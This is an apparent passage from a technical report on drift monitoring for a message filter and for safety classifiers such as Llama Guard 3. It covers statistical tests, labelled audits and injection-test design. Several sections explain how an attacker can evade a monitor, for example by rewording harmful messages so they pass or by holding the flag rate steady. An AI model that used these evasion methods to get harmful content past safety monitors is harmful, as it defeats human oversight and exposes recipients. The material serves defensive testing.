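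To imitate real traffic, Leong built a more varied set of 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing and computer code. On this mixed traffic, the false alarm rate of DeBERTa's monitor rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. It fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold using the mixed traffic. The original rise may understate the problem, because Leong first removed the harmless prompts that DeBERTa scored as harmful, including 62% of the creative writing. Leong ran this test on only one classifier, but any monitor with a threshold set on clean test data could plausibly fail on real traffic.

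The preprint also compares the KS monitor with sequential methods, which are not clearly better overall. When both had the same 500 reference scores, the KS monitor needed 27.5 prompts on average and a betting test needed 35.7. Sequential methods have little evidence to accumulate when a shift is abrupt and large. For weak shifts, Leong simulated streams in which a constant share of inputs came from the shifted distribution. The KS monitor needed a share of 20% to detect the shift in at least 80% of streams, while a CUSUM on the scores needed only 4%, though it took about 930 inputs. At a share of 12%, the CUSUM took 88 inputs and the KS monitor 1,421. The simulation made detection easier because it drew the shifted scores from an artificial distribution and started each monitor at the moment of the shift.

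It is unclear whether the CUSUM would keep its advantage on varied traffic. In one run on the mixed prompts, its false alarm rate rose to nearly 100%, but in another run of nominally the same experiment, it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong could not reconcile the two results and makes no claim about the CUSUM's robustness. The work is a single-author preprint. Its current version lists nineteen corrections to the previous one, and nobody appears to have replicated the work.

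## What the monitor cannot see, and what labelled samples add

A monitor without labels relies on the classifier's output, such as its flags or scores. That output can change even if the mix of true classes has not, and some changes in the mix don't affect it. In both cases, labelling a few hundred messages can show whether the mix has changed when no number of unlabelled messages would.

### One flag rate, two explanations

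Suppose the message filter's flag rate rises from 13.5% to 22%. If its error rates are the usual ones, the base rate has doubled to 20%. But the base rate could still be 10% if the filter now flags 14.4% of harmless messages instead of 5%:

0.90 × 0.10 + 0.144 × 0.90 = 0.22.

A new film with a violent title could have this effect. The filter would then flag 1,300 harmless messages a day instead of 450, and the operator would need to repair the filter, not look for a flood.

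Moderators can tell the two apart by labelling 100 randomly chosen flagged messages. About 82 will be harmful if the base rate has doubled, and about 41 if the filter has become worse on harmless messages. Chance typically shifts these counts by only four or five. Even with 20 labels, a cutoff between 12 and 13 harmful messages would give the wrong answer only 2% to 3% of the time. Moderators review flagged messages anyway, so labelling them adds almost no work.

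Both explanations can also be partly true. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call the assumption behind class shift unverifiable and often unrealistic. In an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common, but its symptoms may also change because the pathogen mutates or vaccines are only partially effective.

### A doubling with no change in the flag rate

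Suppose an attacker adds 1,250 harmful messages, worded so that the filter flags only 13.5% of them, or 169. The filter now flags 1,519 of 11,250 messages, so the flag rate is still 13.5%. But the base rate has doubled to 20%, and 1,181 harmful messages reach their recipients instead of 100.

Labelling flagged messages would not reveal this, because about 70 in 100 would be harmful instead of the usual 67. The filter passed most of the added messages, so in a random sample of 100 passed messages, moderators would find about 12 harmful ones instead of 1. If the operator raises an alarm at five or more, both the false alarm rate and the chance of missing this attack are below 1%.

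The table gives the expected results of both audits for these cases and for two attacks from an earlier section that produce identical flag rates.

| What happened | Base rate | Flag rate | Harmful per 100 flagged | Harmful per 100 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10% | 13.5% | 67 | 1.2 |
| 1,250 harmful added, flagged at the usual 90% | 20% | 22% | 82 | 2.6 |
| Filter flags 14.4% of harmless messages | 10% | 22% | 41 | 1.3 |
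| 1,250 harmful added, flagged at 13.5% | 20% | 13.5% | 70 | 12.1 |
| 10,000 harmless added | 5% | 9.25% | 49 | 0.6 |
| 472 harmful reworded to pass | 10% | 9.25% | 51 | 5.8 |

A monitor's alarms depend only on its signal, so a change that leaves the signal's distribution the same doesn't affect how often the monitor raises alarms. Its power then equals its false alarm rate, and a larger window doesn't help. This is true whether the signal consists of flags, scores or internal representations, although an attacker has more to keep constant when the signal is richer. An attacker can deliberately keep the distribution the same, as Vadillo and colleagues did when they made the original class mix their target.

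The flag rate is one number, but it depends on three unknowns: the base rate and the filter's two error rates. The two audits supply the missing numbers. If F is the flag rate, P the harmful share of flagged messages and M the harmful share of passed ones, then

- base rate = F × P + (1 − F) × M
- true positive rate = F × P / base rate
- false positive rate = F × (1 − P) / (1 − base rate).

For the hidden flood, the base rate is 0.135 × 0.704 + 0.865 × 0.121, or 20%, and the true positive rate is 47.5% instead of 90%. These equations hold however p(x|y) has changed, if the samples are random and the labels are correct. With 100 labels from each group, the standard error of the base rate is 1.1 percentage points on a normal day and 2.9 points during the hidden flood.

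### Shifts too small to see

Even when the signal responds, a shift may be too small to distinguish from chance variation. With a one-day window and a one-sided test on the flag rate at a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor has 90% power only if the base rate rises to about 11.5%.

Small shifts take longer to detect but are not necessarily less damaging. In the earlier table, the monitor took 244 messages to detect a doubling of the base rate and 21,400 to detect a rise to 11%. By then the attacker had added about 27 harmful messages in the first case and about 240 in the second. An attacker who wants to deliver as many harmful messages as possible before an alarm should therefore add them slowly, though one who wants to swamp the moderators has to send them quickly.

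*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of drift detectors, warns that small windows may not capture gradual changes and that large ones may miss rapid ones. A CUSUM collects evidence across days, so it should eventually detect a small shift that continues. But no method can detect a shift smaller than the error in its reference. The flag rate in a reference sample of 300,000 messages has a standard error of 0.06 percentage points, which corresponds to 0.07 points of the base rate. A change of 0.1 points could therefore be an error in the reference, however long the monitor runs.

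### Frozen and updated references

The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) classifies drift detectors partly by whether their reference window is frozen, grows to include all data so far, or slides to cover only recent data. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on e-commerce data, uses a sliding reference on one dataset, comparing each window with the one just before it. On another dataset, it uses a frozen reference, comparing every window with the same sample from before the drift, which requires much less computation.

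Suppose the base rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, so that it doubles in 100 days. If a monitor compares each day with the previous one, the expected difference is about 8.5 flags, while chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of 48. The monitor has a 1.6% chance of raising an alarm each day, instead of the usual 1%. With a frozen reference, it is more likely than not to raise an alarm by the seventh day, when the base rate is 10.7%.

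A longer sliding reference is much safer than a short one. The average message in a 30-day reference is about 15 days old, so once the rise has lasted a month, the current day's value is more than three standard deviations above the reference. To remain nearly undetectable, the rise would have to slow to about 0.01 points a day. At that pace, the base rate would take almost three years to double.

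Updating the reference also affects how a monitor detects sudden shifts. If the base rate doubles overnight to 20% and stays there, a monitor that uses the previous day as its reference raises an alarm on the first day and then stops, because its reference is now also 20%. When the attack ends, a two-sided test raises another alarm, even though traffic has returned to normal.

However, a frozen reference goes out of date. If the service gains users in a new country and the base rate settles at 12% for ordinary reasons, the monitor will raise an alarm on over 99% of days. The operator will then either ignore it or widen its limits, and either response makes it useless against attacks. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) shows that common choices of reference each leave some kinds of drift undetected, and that which kinds are missed depends on the windows the detector compares,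 not on how it measures the difference between them.

A reasonable compromise is to run both kinds and to replace the frozen reference only after a labelled audit has measured the new base rate. Two hundred labels would measure it to within about two percentage points, which is precise enough to keep a doubling from being accepted as normal, but not a series of small changes. The operator should therefore compare each new reference with both the original and the previous one, and should retest the monitor after each update, since it may miss campaigns it used to catch.

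### How much an adversary can hide in theory

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) studies how much an adversary can change a random sample without any test being able to detect it. The sample consists of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The adversary sees all n numbers and can raise or lower each by a fixed amount a, or leave it unchanged. The tester knows the distribution and a, sees only the final numbers, and has to decide whether they were changed.

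For large n, there is a sharp limit on the share of numbers that the adversary can change without detection. By Smirnov's formula, the limit is about 99% if each change is one standard deviation, 63% if it is two, and 27% if it is three. If the adversary has to change more than this, a reliable test exists. Up to the limit, the adversary can choose the changes so that the result is still a set of independent normal numbers, so no test can do better than guessing, even if the tester knows the adversary's strategy.

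Part of Smirnov's proof uses a biased coin, and the message filter's flags behave like one that lands on "pass" 86.5% of the time. An adversary who controls every message and sees how the filter would classify each one could rework all 1,350 flagged messages so that they pass, and 1,350 randomly chosen passed ones so that the filter flags them. This changes 27% of the messages and leaves the flag rate at 13.5%. The filter would catch about 16 harmful messages instead of 900, and no test on its flags could detect this. Changing more than 27% of the messages would raise the flag rate. An audit of 100 flagged messages would reveal the swap, because about one would be harmful instead of 67.

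An adversary gains a large advantage by seeing the data first. Suppose the adversary has to move each of 10,000 numbers up or down by the same amount. Smirnov's formulas imply that an adversary who sees the numbers first can move each by 0.6 standard deviations with almost no risk of detection. If the adversary has to fix the changes in advance, the monitor can detect even changes of 0.25 standard deviations by adding up the squares of the numbers, with error rates of about 2%.

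Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin (2024), in *Can we spot a fake?*, prove a more general result for a single data point with n coordinates, to which the adversary adds one of a fixed set of vectors. In the simplest case, the adversary can add any sufficiently long vector. A point drawn from a standard normal distribution lies about √n from the origin, so an adversary who can move it by about 2√n can reflect it through the origin, which leaves its distribution unchanged. Much longer moves put the point abnormally far from the origin, which a simple test detects. If the adversary can change only s of the n coordinates, the length beyond which moves become detectable is proportional to √(s × log(en/s)), where e ≈ 2.718.

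Their theorem guarantees detection above a certain size, and this part extends to data with any distribution. The guarantee that undetectable fakes exist requires a highly symmetric set of allowed changes, and Mendelson and colleagues extend it only to data with independent, symmetric and bounded coordinates. They conjectured a formula for less symmetric sets, but Huang (2026) disproved it in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, so the general case remains open.

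These results don't give a limit for a real message stream, because messages are not normally distributed random numbers, the operator doesn't know their exact distribution, and an attacker usually controls only some of them and can't see the rest in advance. The attacker's limits make hiding harder, while the other two differences could make it easier or harder. The theorems do show that some changes are undetectable in principle, so a better statistical test won't always help. However, the tester in these models sees only the altered data, and an operator can often get more information.

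### What the operator can add, and what it costs

A random labelled audit is the most dependable addition, because attackers cannot avoid it if they cannot predict which messages moderators will check. In the earlier example, moderators can review 1,500 messages a day and the filter flags 1,350, so an audit of 100 passed messages uses two thirds of the spare capacity. A flood would take up all of that capacity, so the operator has to reserve some for the audit in advance. User reports cannot replace the audit, because an attacker influences who receives the messages, and some harmful messages go to people who will not report them.

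Labels are not much more efficient than flags when the filter works normally. Detecting a doubling of the base rate, with a 1% false alarm rate and 90% power, takes about 147 labelled messages from the whole stream, compared with 244 unlabelled ones. Detecting a rise to 11% takes about 12,100 labels, or 200 hours of work at a minute each. An audit is useful because it remains valid when the filter's error rates change, but it is a poor tool for finding small shifts. Labelling mistakes matter most among passed messages. If moderators wrongly label 2% of harmless messages as harmful, they will label about three in every 100 passed messages as harmful on a normal day, instead of one.

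When a monitor tracks several signals, an attacker has to hold all of them steady to stay undetected. The hidden flood leaves the flag rate unchanged but raises total traffic by 12.5%, and it may also change the scores, the length of messages or the languages in them. But each added signal also adds false alarms, so each test has to be stricter to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same. With five independent signals, the flag-rate test's daily chance of detecting a rise to 11% drops from 56% to 35%.

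Splitting the stream by source can make a small shift obvious. Suppose new accounts normally send 500 messages a day, with the usual flag rate, and an attacker uses new accounts to add the 112 harmful messages that raise the overall base rate to 11%. The flag rate among new accounts doubles to about 27%, which is ten standard deviations above normal. The hidden flood would not change this group's flag rate, but it would increase the group's traffic from 500 messages a day to 1,750. Splitting also has drawbacks. A monitor with 100 groups and a 1% daily false alarm rate in each averages one false alarm a day. Small groups contain too few messages for a sensitive test, and the operator has to keep records of who sends what. An attacker can also spread messages over many old or stolen accounts.

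A second classifier helps if it makes different mistakes. If the added messages in the hidden flood were worded to fool only the first filter, a second with the usual error rates would flag 90% of them, and its flag rate would rise to 22%. The operator could also count the messages that the first filter passes and the second flags. If the two make independent mistakes within each class, there would be about 520 of these on a normal day and 1,490 during the flood. But two filters trained on similar data will share many mistakes, and the operator has to pay for and maintain both. Research on malware gives some support for running a separate detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks that succeed against a classifier sometimes work poorly against the drift detector beside it.

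### Testing for harm instead of change

An operator with a steady supply of labels can monitor the filter's errors directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a sequential test for this, which ignores shifts that do little harm. The operator chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance, which is the increase in average loss that is still acceptable. The test then has three steps:

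1. Use labelled data from before deployment to compute an upper bound on the normal average loss.
2. After each new label, compute a lower bound on the average loss since deployment. This bound has to hold at all times together, with a chosen probability.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the average loss never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities, for example 5% if each is 2.5%. The test requires independent inputs and a loss with a fixed maximum, but the shift can be of any kind. Labels can arrive late or cover only some inputs, but the labelled ones should be a random sample for the result to apply to the whole stream.

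For the message filter, the normal error is 5.5%. A flood that doubles the base rate raises it to 6.0%, so a test with a tolerance of five percentage points would classify the flood as benign. If the filter instead flags 14.4% of harmless messages, the error is 14%, and during the hidden flood it is 14.5%. The test can therefore distinguish the two explanations of a 22% flag rate, and it can detect the flood that leaves the flag rate unchanged. But it misses an ordinary flood that overloads the moderators. Podkopaev and Ramdas make the same point with simulated data, in which the error changes linearly with the class proportions and can go up or down. An operator who cares about harmful messages that get through should choose a loss that counts only those messages. As a share of all messages, they double from 1% to 2% in the ordinary flood and reach 10.5% in the hidden one. A version of the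 test for relative increases could then use a tolerance of, say, 50%.

In experiments on handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted the images and tested whether the error had risen by more than ten points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person. A monitor that compared the images themselves could easily have raised an alarm for every distortion.

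The test is slow to detect a shift that begins late, because it averages the loss over the whole period since deployment. If the hidden flood begins after 1,000 normal labelled messages, the average loss exceeds 10.5% only after another 1,250 labels, even without sampling error. At 100 labels a day, that takes more than twelve days. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and guarantees only an average run length, which is the mean time before a false alarm. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a betting test on the current expected loss instead of its average since deployment. Each step multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + λ × (loss − limit), where λ is a stake chosen before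 the label arrives, so the wealth tends to grow only when the expected loss exceeds the limit. However, they assume that a label follows every decision. All of these tests detect larger increases more easily, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected delay that falls as the increase in loss grows.

A few true labels go further when combined with many synthetic ones, as Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) show in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. In its simplest form, their estimate is

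average loss with synthetic labels on unlabelled inputs + average of (true loss − loss with synthetic labels) on labelled inputs.

The second term corrects the bias of the first, so the estimate is right on average even if the model that supplies the synthetic labels is bad. A good model only makes the estimate less variable. In one experiment, researchers gradually added noise to photographs and supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled images per step. The average loss crossed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the monitor that used only true labels at about step 800, while a monitor without labels raised none in the period tested. With a language model that answered questions, the limit was crossed at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The combined monitor's alarms were only modestly earlier, and these tests allowed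 a 25% probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is more than most operators would accept.

### Estimating errors without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas to streams without labels. The method trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. Such predictions are usually poor, so the monitor uses them only to sort inputs into high and low expected error. On labelled data from before deployment, it chooses thresholds for true and predicted error that find as many high-error inputs as possible while no more than 20% of the inputs selected are mistakes. After deployment, it tracks the share of inputs above the predicted-error threshold and raises an alarm when a lower bound on the share of high errors becomes too large.

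Its guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of inputs the second model wrongly selects, by predicting a high error when the true error is low, doesn't rise after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. They argue that a large violation would require a shift that specifically targets these rare inputs. An adversary could cause such a shift by sending harmless messages that look difficult to classify.

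In tests on thousands of simulated shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which averages the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, so a crude estimate of error was enough. On real differences between US states and years in census data, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts and the simpler version detected 1%. In that test, 2% of the full method's alarms were false. The 48% detection rate is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the 83%.

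Neither figure applies to an attack like the hidden flood. The second model learns from the filter's past mistakes, so it will probably predict a low error for a new kind of harmful message that the filter confidently passes. The assumption limits false alarms but does not ensure detection. Zhang and colleagues object more generally that the assumptions behind label-free tests are hard to validate, and validating them would require the labels the method is meant to replace.

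### Why an alarm cannot establish intent

Neither a monitor nor a labelled audit shows whether an attacker caused a shift. Suppose an election causes people to send 1,250 additional threats, and on another day an attacker sends 1,250 threats with the same wording. The two streams have the same distribution, so every test based on that distribution gives the same result for both. In the attack model of Biggio and colleagues, the variable A records whether an attacker manipulated an input, but a monitor observes only the inputs, and a labelled audit adds only their true classes. Bar-Shalom and colleagues note that inputs may deviate for benign or malicious reasons, and they do not try to characterise the type of shift their detector finds. Leong's monitor raised alarms both for jailbreaks and for prompts that mix languages, which many people write for ordinary reasons.

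Evidence about the sources of the messages can distinguish an attack from a natural surge, because attackers and ordinary users tend to differ in ways that the text doesn't show. Suppose that, in the operator's experience, one in ten surges of this size is an attack. If attacks and natural surges produce the same messages, the probability of an attack is still 10% after the alarm. The operator then finds that most of the additional messages came from accounts less than a day old. If this is true of 60% of attacks and 2% of natural surges (both figures are invented), the odds of an attack rise from 1:9 to 30:9, a probability of 77%.

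Shared payment details, identical timing and near-identical messages from supposedly unrelated accounts would be further evidence of coordination. But each can have an innocent explanation. A news event also brings in new users, and people forward the same message to their friends. An attacker using stolen accounts may leave few such traces. Even good evidence of coordination identifies only the accounts, not the person behind them or that person's purpose. A flood of threats could be meant to frighten its recipients, exhaust the moderators or hide one particular message.

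## Designing a periodic verification test

A monitor that has raised no alarm for six months may have had nothing to detect, or it may have stopped working. Normal operation rarely shows which, because real attacks are uncommon and some leave the monitor's signal unchanged. An operator can find out with an injection test, deliberately causing a known shift and checking whether an alarm follows. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends a similar test for backdoor attacks, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that a hidden trigger later makes the model fail. Because testers cannot try every possible trigger, it advises simulating an attack and checking that the monitor detects the failure. When testers inject a class shift, they also know its exact size and start time.

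### The steps of the test

A complete injection test has seven steps:

1. Write down the smallest shift that the monitor must catch and the longest delay that the service can tolerate.
2. Choose which classes will change, and which kinds of message within them.
3. Build the shifted stream from messages whose true classes are known.
4. Draw the start time at random and keep it secret from the people who run the monitor.
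5. Run a paired control stream, which is the same traffic without the shift.
6. Record whether and when an alarm came, what it reported and what people did about it.
7. Remove the test messages from live statistics, reference samples and training data.

The tester should finish the first step before looking at what the monitor can detect, or they will tend to set the requirement to match it. For the message filter, the moderators' spare capacity of 150 flagged messages a day suggests the smallest shift the monitor should detect. An additional 167 harmful messages a day would use up that capacity and raise the base rate from 10% to about 11.5%. A larger flood would create a backlog that grows every day, so the operator might require an alarm within one day of a rise to 11.5%. A one-day window is only just large enough, with a power of about 90% at a false alarm rate of 1%. A test that only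 doubled the base rate would be easy to pass and wouldn't show whether the monitor met this requirement.

The test's power also depends on the kind of harmful message injected. In an earlier example, the filter caught 95% of threats but only 70% of scams. The one-day test has a power of about 94% if the 167 additional messages are all threats, but only about 65% if they are all scams. A tester who always injects threats would overestimate how well the monitor detects a flood of scams, so the kind of message should vary from test to test.

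The shift should start only after a period of normal traffic, because some monitors, such as a betting test that never resets, detect late shifts much more slowly. The tester can draw the start time from a range of several days and give a written copy to someone outside the monitoring team, who can later confirm that nobody changed the time to fit the result.

Without a control, a false alarm during the test looks like a detection. In a five-day test, a monitor with a 5% daily false alarm rate would raise an alarm about 23% of the time even if it had no power to detect the shift. In a replay, the tester runs the monitor twice, with and without the injected messages. In a live test, the tester cannot repeat the traffic but can delete the injected messages from the log and run a copy of the monitor on the rest. This works if the injected messages did not change how other people behaved.

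A test can also measure how much harm the monitor prevents. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of monitors for autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, describes experiments that run the same simulated driving scenarios with and without the monitor to measure how much dangerous behaviour it prevents. For the message filter, the equivalent would be to compare how many harmful messages reach recipients when moderators respond to alarms and when they do not.

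The test record should include the time of the alarm, the reported direction and size of the shift, who received the alarm, when they opened it, and whether they took the labelled samples that the operator's instructions call for. The direction matters because an alarm that reports a fall after the tester doubles the base rate would mislead the moderators, even though the monitor detected a change. The opening time matters because an alarm that arrives within minutes but sits unread over a weekend has, in practice, a delay of two days.

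Removing the test messages afterward is easy to neglect. If 1,250 harmful test messages stayed in a 30-day reference sample, the normal flag rate would appear to be 13.8% instead of 13.5%. That error is about five times the reference rate's standard error, and it makes the monitor less sensitive to real floods. The tester needs an identifier for each test message to find it again, but should store the identifiers separately from the messages because a visible tag could affect the filter. If the filter adjusts to the current class mix, the operator also has to recompute that mix without the test messages.

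### Building the shifted stream

Lipton and colleagues describe three ways to simulate a class shift from existing labelled data. The simplest, knock-out shift, removes a fraction δ of one class. If the class had a share b, its new share is

b × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ × b).

Suppose a recorded day has 1,000 harmful messages and 9,000 harmless ones. Removing half of the harmful messages leaves 500 out of 9,500, which lowers the base rate from 10% to 5.3%. To raise it to 20% by removing messages alone, the tester has to remove 5,000 harmless ones, which halves the total traffic.

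The term "knock-out" is used for shifts that raise a class's share and for shifts that lower it. Lipton and colleagues removed examples from the reference data, and Rabanser and colleagues removed them from the test data. With ten equal classes, removing half of one class raises its share from 5.3% to 10% in the first design and lowers it from 10% to 5.3% in the second. A monitor with only an upper limit on the share could pass the first test and fail the second.

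Tweak-one shift gives one class a chosen share ρ and divides the rest equally among the other classes. Lipton and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, with values of ρ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Equal division suits a dataset with equally common classes, but it would produce unrealistic message traffic. Suppose a service's traffic is 90% harmless messages, 8% threats and 2% scams, and the tester wants to raise scams to 20%. Equal division would give 40% harmless messages and 40% threats. Keeping the other classes in their original ratio is better, and gives 73.5% harmless messages and 6.5% threats. The flag rate is then about 24%, and almost all of the change comes from scams.

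The third method draws the whole mix at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. Software generates a random number for each class from a gamma distribution with shape α, then divides each number by their sum. The mixes are very uneven when α is small and become nearly equal as α grows. Lipton and colleagues used α values of 0.1, 1 and 10 on handwritten digits. Each digit's share averages 10% in all three cases, but its standard deviation is about 21, 9 and 3 percentage points respectively.

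For the message service, the tester can centre the draws on the normal mix by giving each class its own shape, such as 90 for harmless messages, 8 for threats and 2 for scams. The combined share of harmful messages then averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. One draw might have 86% harmless messages, 11% threats and 3% scams. Random mixes are good for finding combinations nobody thought to test. However, some draws barely differ from normal and others differ a lot, which makes an average detection rate hard to interpret, so the tester should group the results by the size of the shift. Attackers do not choose mixes at random, so a monitor that detects 95% of the draws may still miss the mix an attacker would prefer.

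All three methods need true labels, because using the filter's own output instead makes the test easier than the tester intended. Suppose the tester takes 1,250 messages that the filter flagged last month and adds them to a normal day as "harmful" ones. Only about 833 are really harmful, so the true base rate rises to 16.3% instead of the intended 20%. But the filter flags all 1,250 again, so the flag rate rises to 23.1%, more than a real doubling of the base rate would cause. The added messages also include none of the harmful ones that the filter tends to miss.

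The supply of labelled messages also limits the test. Lipton and colleagues draw examples with replacement, so the same one can appear several times. If a day has 10,000 messages and 20% must be scams, a tester with only 200 scams has to use each one ten times on average. Some monitors would detect the repetition instead of the change in mix. Drawing harmless messages one at a time breaks up the clumps and daily cycles of real traffic, which makes false alarms look rarer than they are. The tester can avoid this by using whole recorded days as the background and adding test messages to them.

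### Timing, direction and misclassified inputs

An abrupt shift reaches its full size at once and gives the clearest measure of delay. In a ramped shift, the share rises gradually, so the tester should record both the number of messages before the alarm and the share reached by then. Suppose the base rate rises by one percentage point a day, starting at 11%. A one-sided daily test on the flag rate, with a false alarm rate of 1%, has a 56% chance of raising an alarm on the first day and will almost certainly have raised one by the end of the second.

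Brief shifts are useful for finding weaknesses in the choice of window. If the base rate doubles for one hour, about 417 messages, the day's total rises by only about 35 flags. This is about one standard deviation, and the daily test detects it roughly 10% of the time. Hourly windows detect the shift about 99% of the time if it coincides with one window, and about 80% if it is split evenly between two. This dependence on alignment is another reason to draw the start time at random. However, hourly windows with the same false alarm rate per window produce a false alarm about every four days.

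Every test programme should include dilution as well as flooding. A monitor set up to detect floods may have only an upper limit, in which case it will never detect dilution. Removing harmful messages from a recording is an easier way to lower the base rate than adding harmless ones, but it does not reproduce the increase in traffic that a real dilution would cause.

The hardest shifts to build are those made of messages that the filter misclassifies. To reproduce the hidden flood of the previous section from recorded traffic, the tester would need 1,081 harmful messages that the filter had passed. Only about 1.2% of passed messages are harmful, so the tester would need about 93,500 of them labeled to find that many. It is more practical to have people or a language model reword known harmful messages until the filter passes them. Rabanser and colleagues did something similar with images,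 altering 10%, 50% or all of them with a standard attack that makes small changes to cause misclassification.

The test plan should state in advance which part of the system ought to detect each shift. A monitor of the flag rate cannot detect the hidden flood, so it is not expected to raise an alarm, but the labelled audit of passed messages is. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they do not offer their detectors as a defence against worst-case attacks. Their methods compress each input before testing it, and many different inputs can have the same compressed form.

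### An injection panel on a safety classifier

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) gives the fullest published example close to the message filter. It tests a monitor for Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier that also appeared in Leong's benchmark. In this test, Llama Guard 3 classified pairs of a user's prompt and a language model's response from WildGuardMix, a public dataset with human safety labels.

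Their monitor tracks the estimated reliability of Llama Guard's verdicts rather than the class mix itself. A simple statistical model uses Llama Guard's internal representation of each item to estimate the probability that Llama Guard's verdict agrees with the operator's written policy. The monitor counts the items with a probability below 50% and those below 95%, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, which gives four counts. Each count feeds a running score much like a CUSUM, and the monitor raises an alarm when any score reaches its threshold. Separating the counts by verdict helps because a wrong "safe" verdict lets something harmful through, whereas a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless.

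Each run began with 2,000 items of clean traffic, with none from the injected category. Over the next 19,000 items, the probability that an item came from that category rose steadily from zero to 30%. Sandoval and Topcu used ten categories of harm, including fraud, violence and disinformation, and ran each with ten random seeds. They had excluded all ten categories from the estimator's training data.

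The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. The median attack share at the first alarm was 11.5%, reached about 7,300 items after the injection began, including roughly 420 injected items. Medians for individual categories ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%, or about 4,000 to 10,000 items after the injection began. A tester who used only the easiest category would have expected an alarm in less than half the time the hardest one needed.

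All 100 first alarms came from the counts for "safe" verdicts, because the injected categories mainly caused Llama Guard to miss harmful items. No natural category caused more wrongful blocking than missed harm, so Sandoval and Topcu tested the counts for "unsafe" verdicts by building two further campaigns from harmless items that Llama Guard blocked. The monitor detected each campaign in all ten runs, at a median share of 5.7%, and those alarms came from the "unsafe" counts.

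On clean traffic, the monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs (15.6%), within the 30% that Sandoval and Topcu had designed it to allow. At that rate, a service with 10,000 messages a day would have a false alarm about every 11 days. The 90 runs were not independent, because they were random versions of a single composed stream. That stream belonged to an eleventh category, which Sandoval and Topcu had used to choose some of the monitor's settings. On the 60 versions they had not used for this, the monitor raised 10 false alarms (16.7%).

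The clean runs give an overall false alarm rate, but they are not paired controls, which would repeat each attack run without the injection. Some of the 100 alarms may therefore have been false alarms that happened to occur during an injection. Only about one clean run in six had any alarm, so false alarms cannot account for most of the 100, but they may have made some delays look shorter.

Sandoval and Topcu compared their monitor with a KS test on the classifier's scores and with average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts the items on which the classifier has low confidence. They ran all three on the same streams and set each monitor's threshold to allow a false alarm in up to 30% of clean streams.

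| Monitor | Attack runs with an alarm | Median attack share at first alarm | Clean runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and Topcu's | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |
| ATC | not reported | not reported | 90 of 90 |

Their monitor raised its alarm about 1,200 items earlier than the KS test, but the KS test had no false alarms. A lower threshold would make the KS test faster, so the comparison does not show which is better at the same actual false alarm rate. An operator with few people to investigate alarms could reasonably choose the KS test, which is also simpler and needs no access to the classifier's internal state.

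ATC failed because two sets of normal data differed slightly. Low-confidence items made up 6.1% of the data used to set its threshold and 7.3% of the clean traffic that followed. It would probably have raised an alarm during every attack too, so it would have scored perfectly on a test without clean runs.

### What followed the alarms

Sandoval and Topcu also tested a response to the alarms in 100 further episodes. After an alarm, their system obtained 300 labels, updated the estimator and checked the result on another 300 labelled items. If the update failed the check, the system obtained more labels and tried again, up to a limit of four attempts. It passed in 79 episodes, usually at the first attempt. But in 35 of those, the updated version caught no larger share of harmful items than the old one. The old version may already have been good enough in those cases, because the check required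 only that performance stay within five percentage points of its level before the shift. Recording only whether the response passed would therefore not show whether the update improved detection.

A further experiment shows why a monitor that has passed a test needs to be tested again later. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of campaigns, with a different category in each campaign. After each successful repair, they added the latest category to the reference data, at the share it had reached when the alarm came, and recalibrated the monitor. In two of the sequences, a later campaign raised no alarm. Fraud went undetected as the fifth campaign in one sequence, when injected material already made up 54% of the reference data, and material harm went undetected as the fourth in the other, when that share was 43%. The monitor had detected both categories in all ten runs of the main panel.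 Without an alarm, the system requested no labels, so Sandoval and Topcu could not confirm whether the undetected campaigns were harmless.

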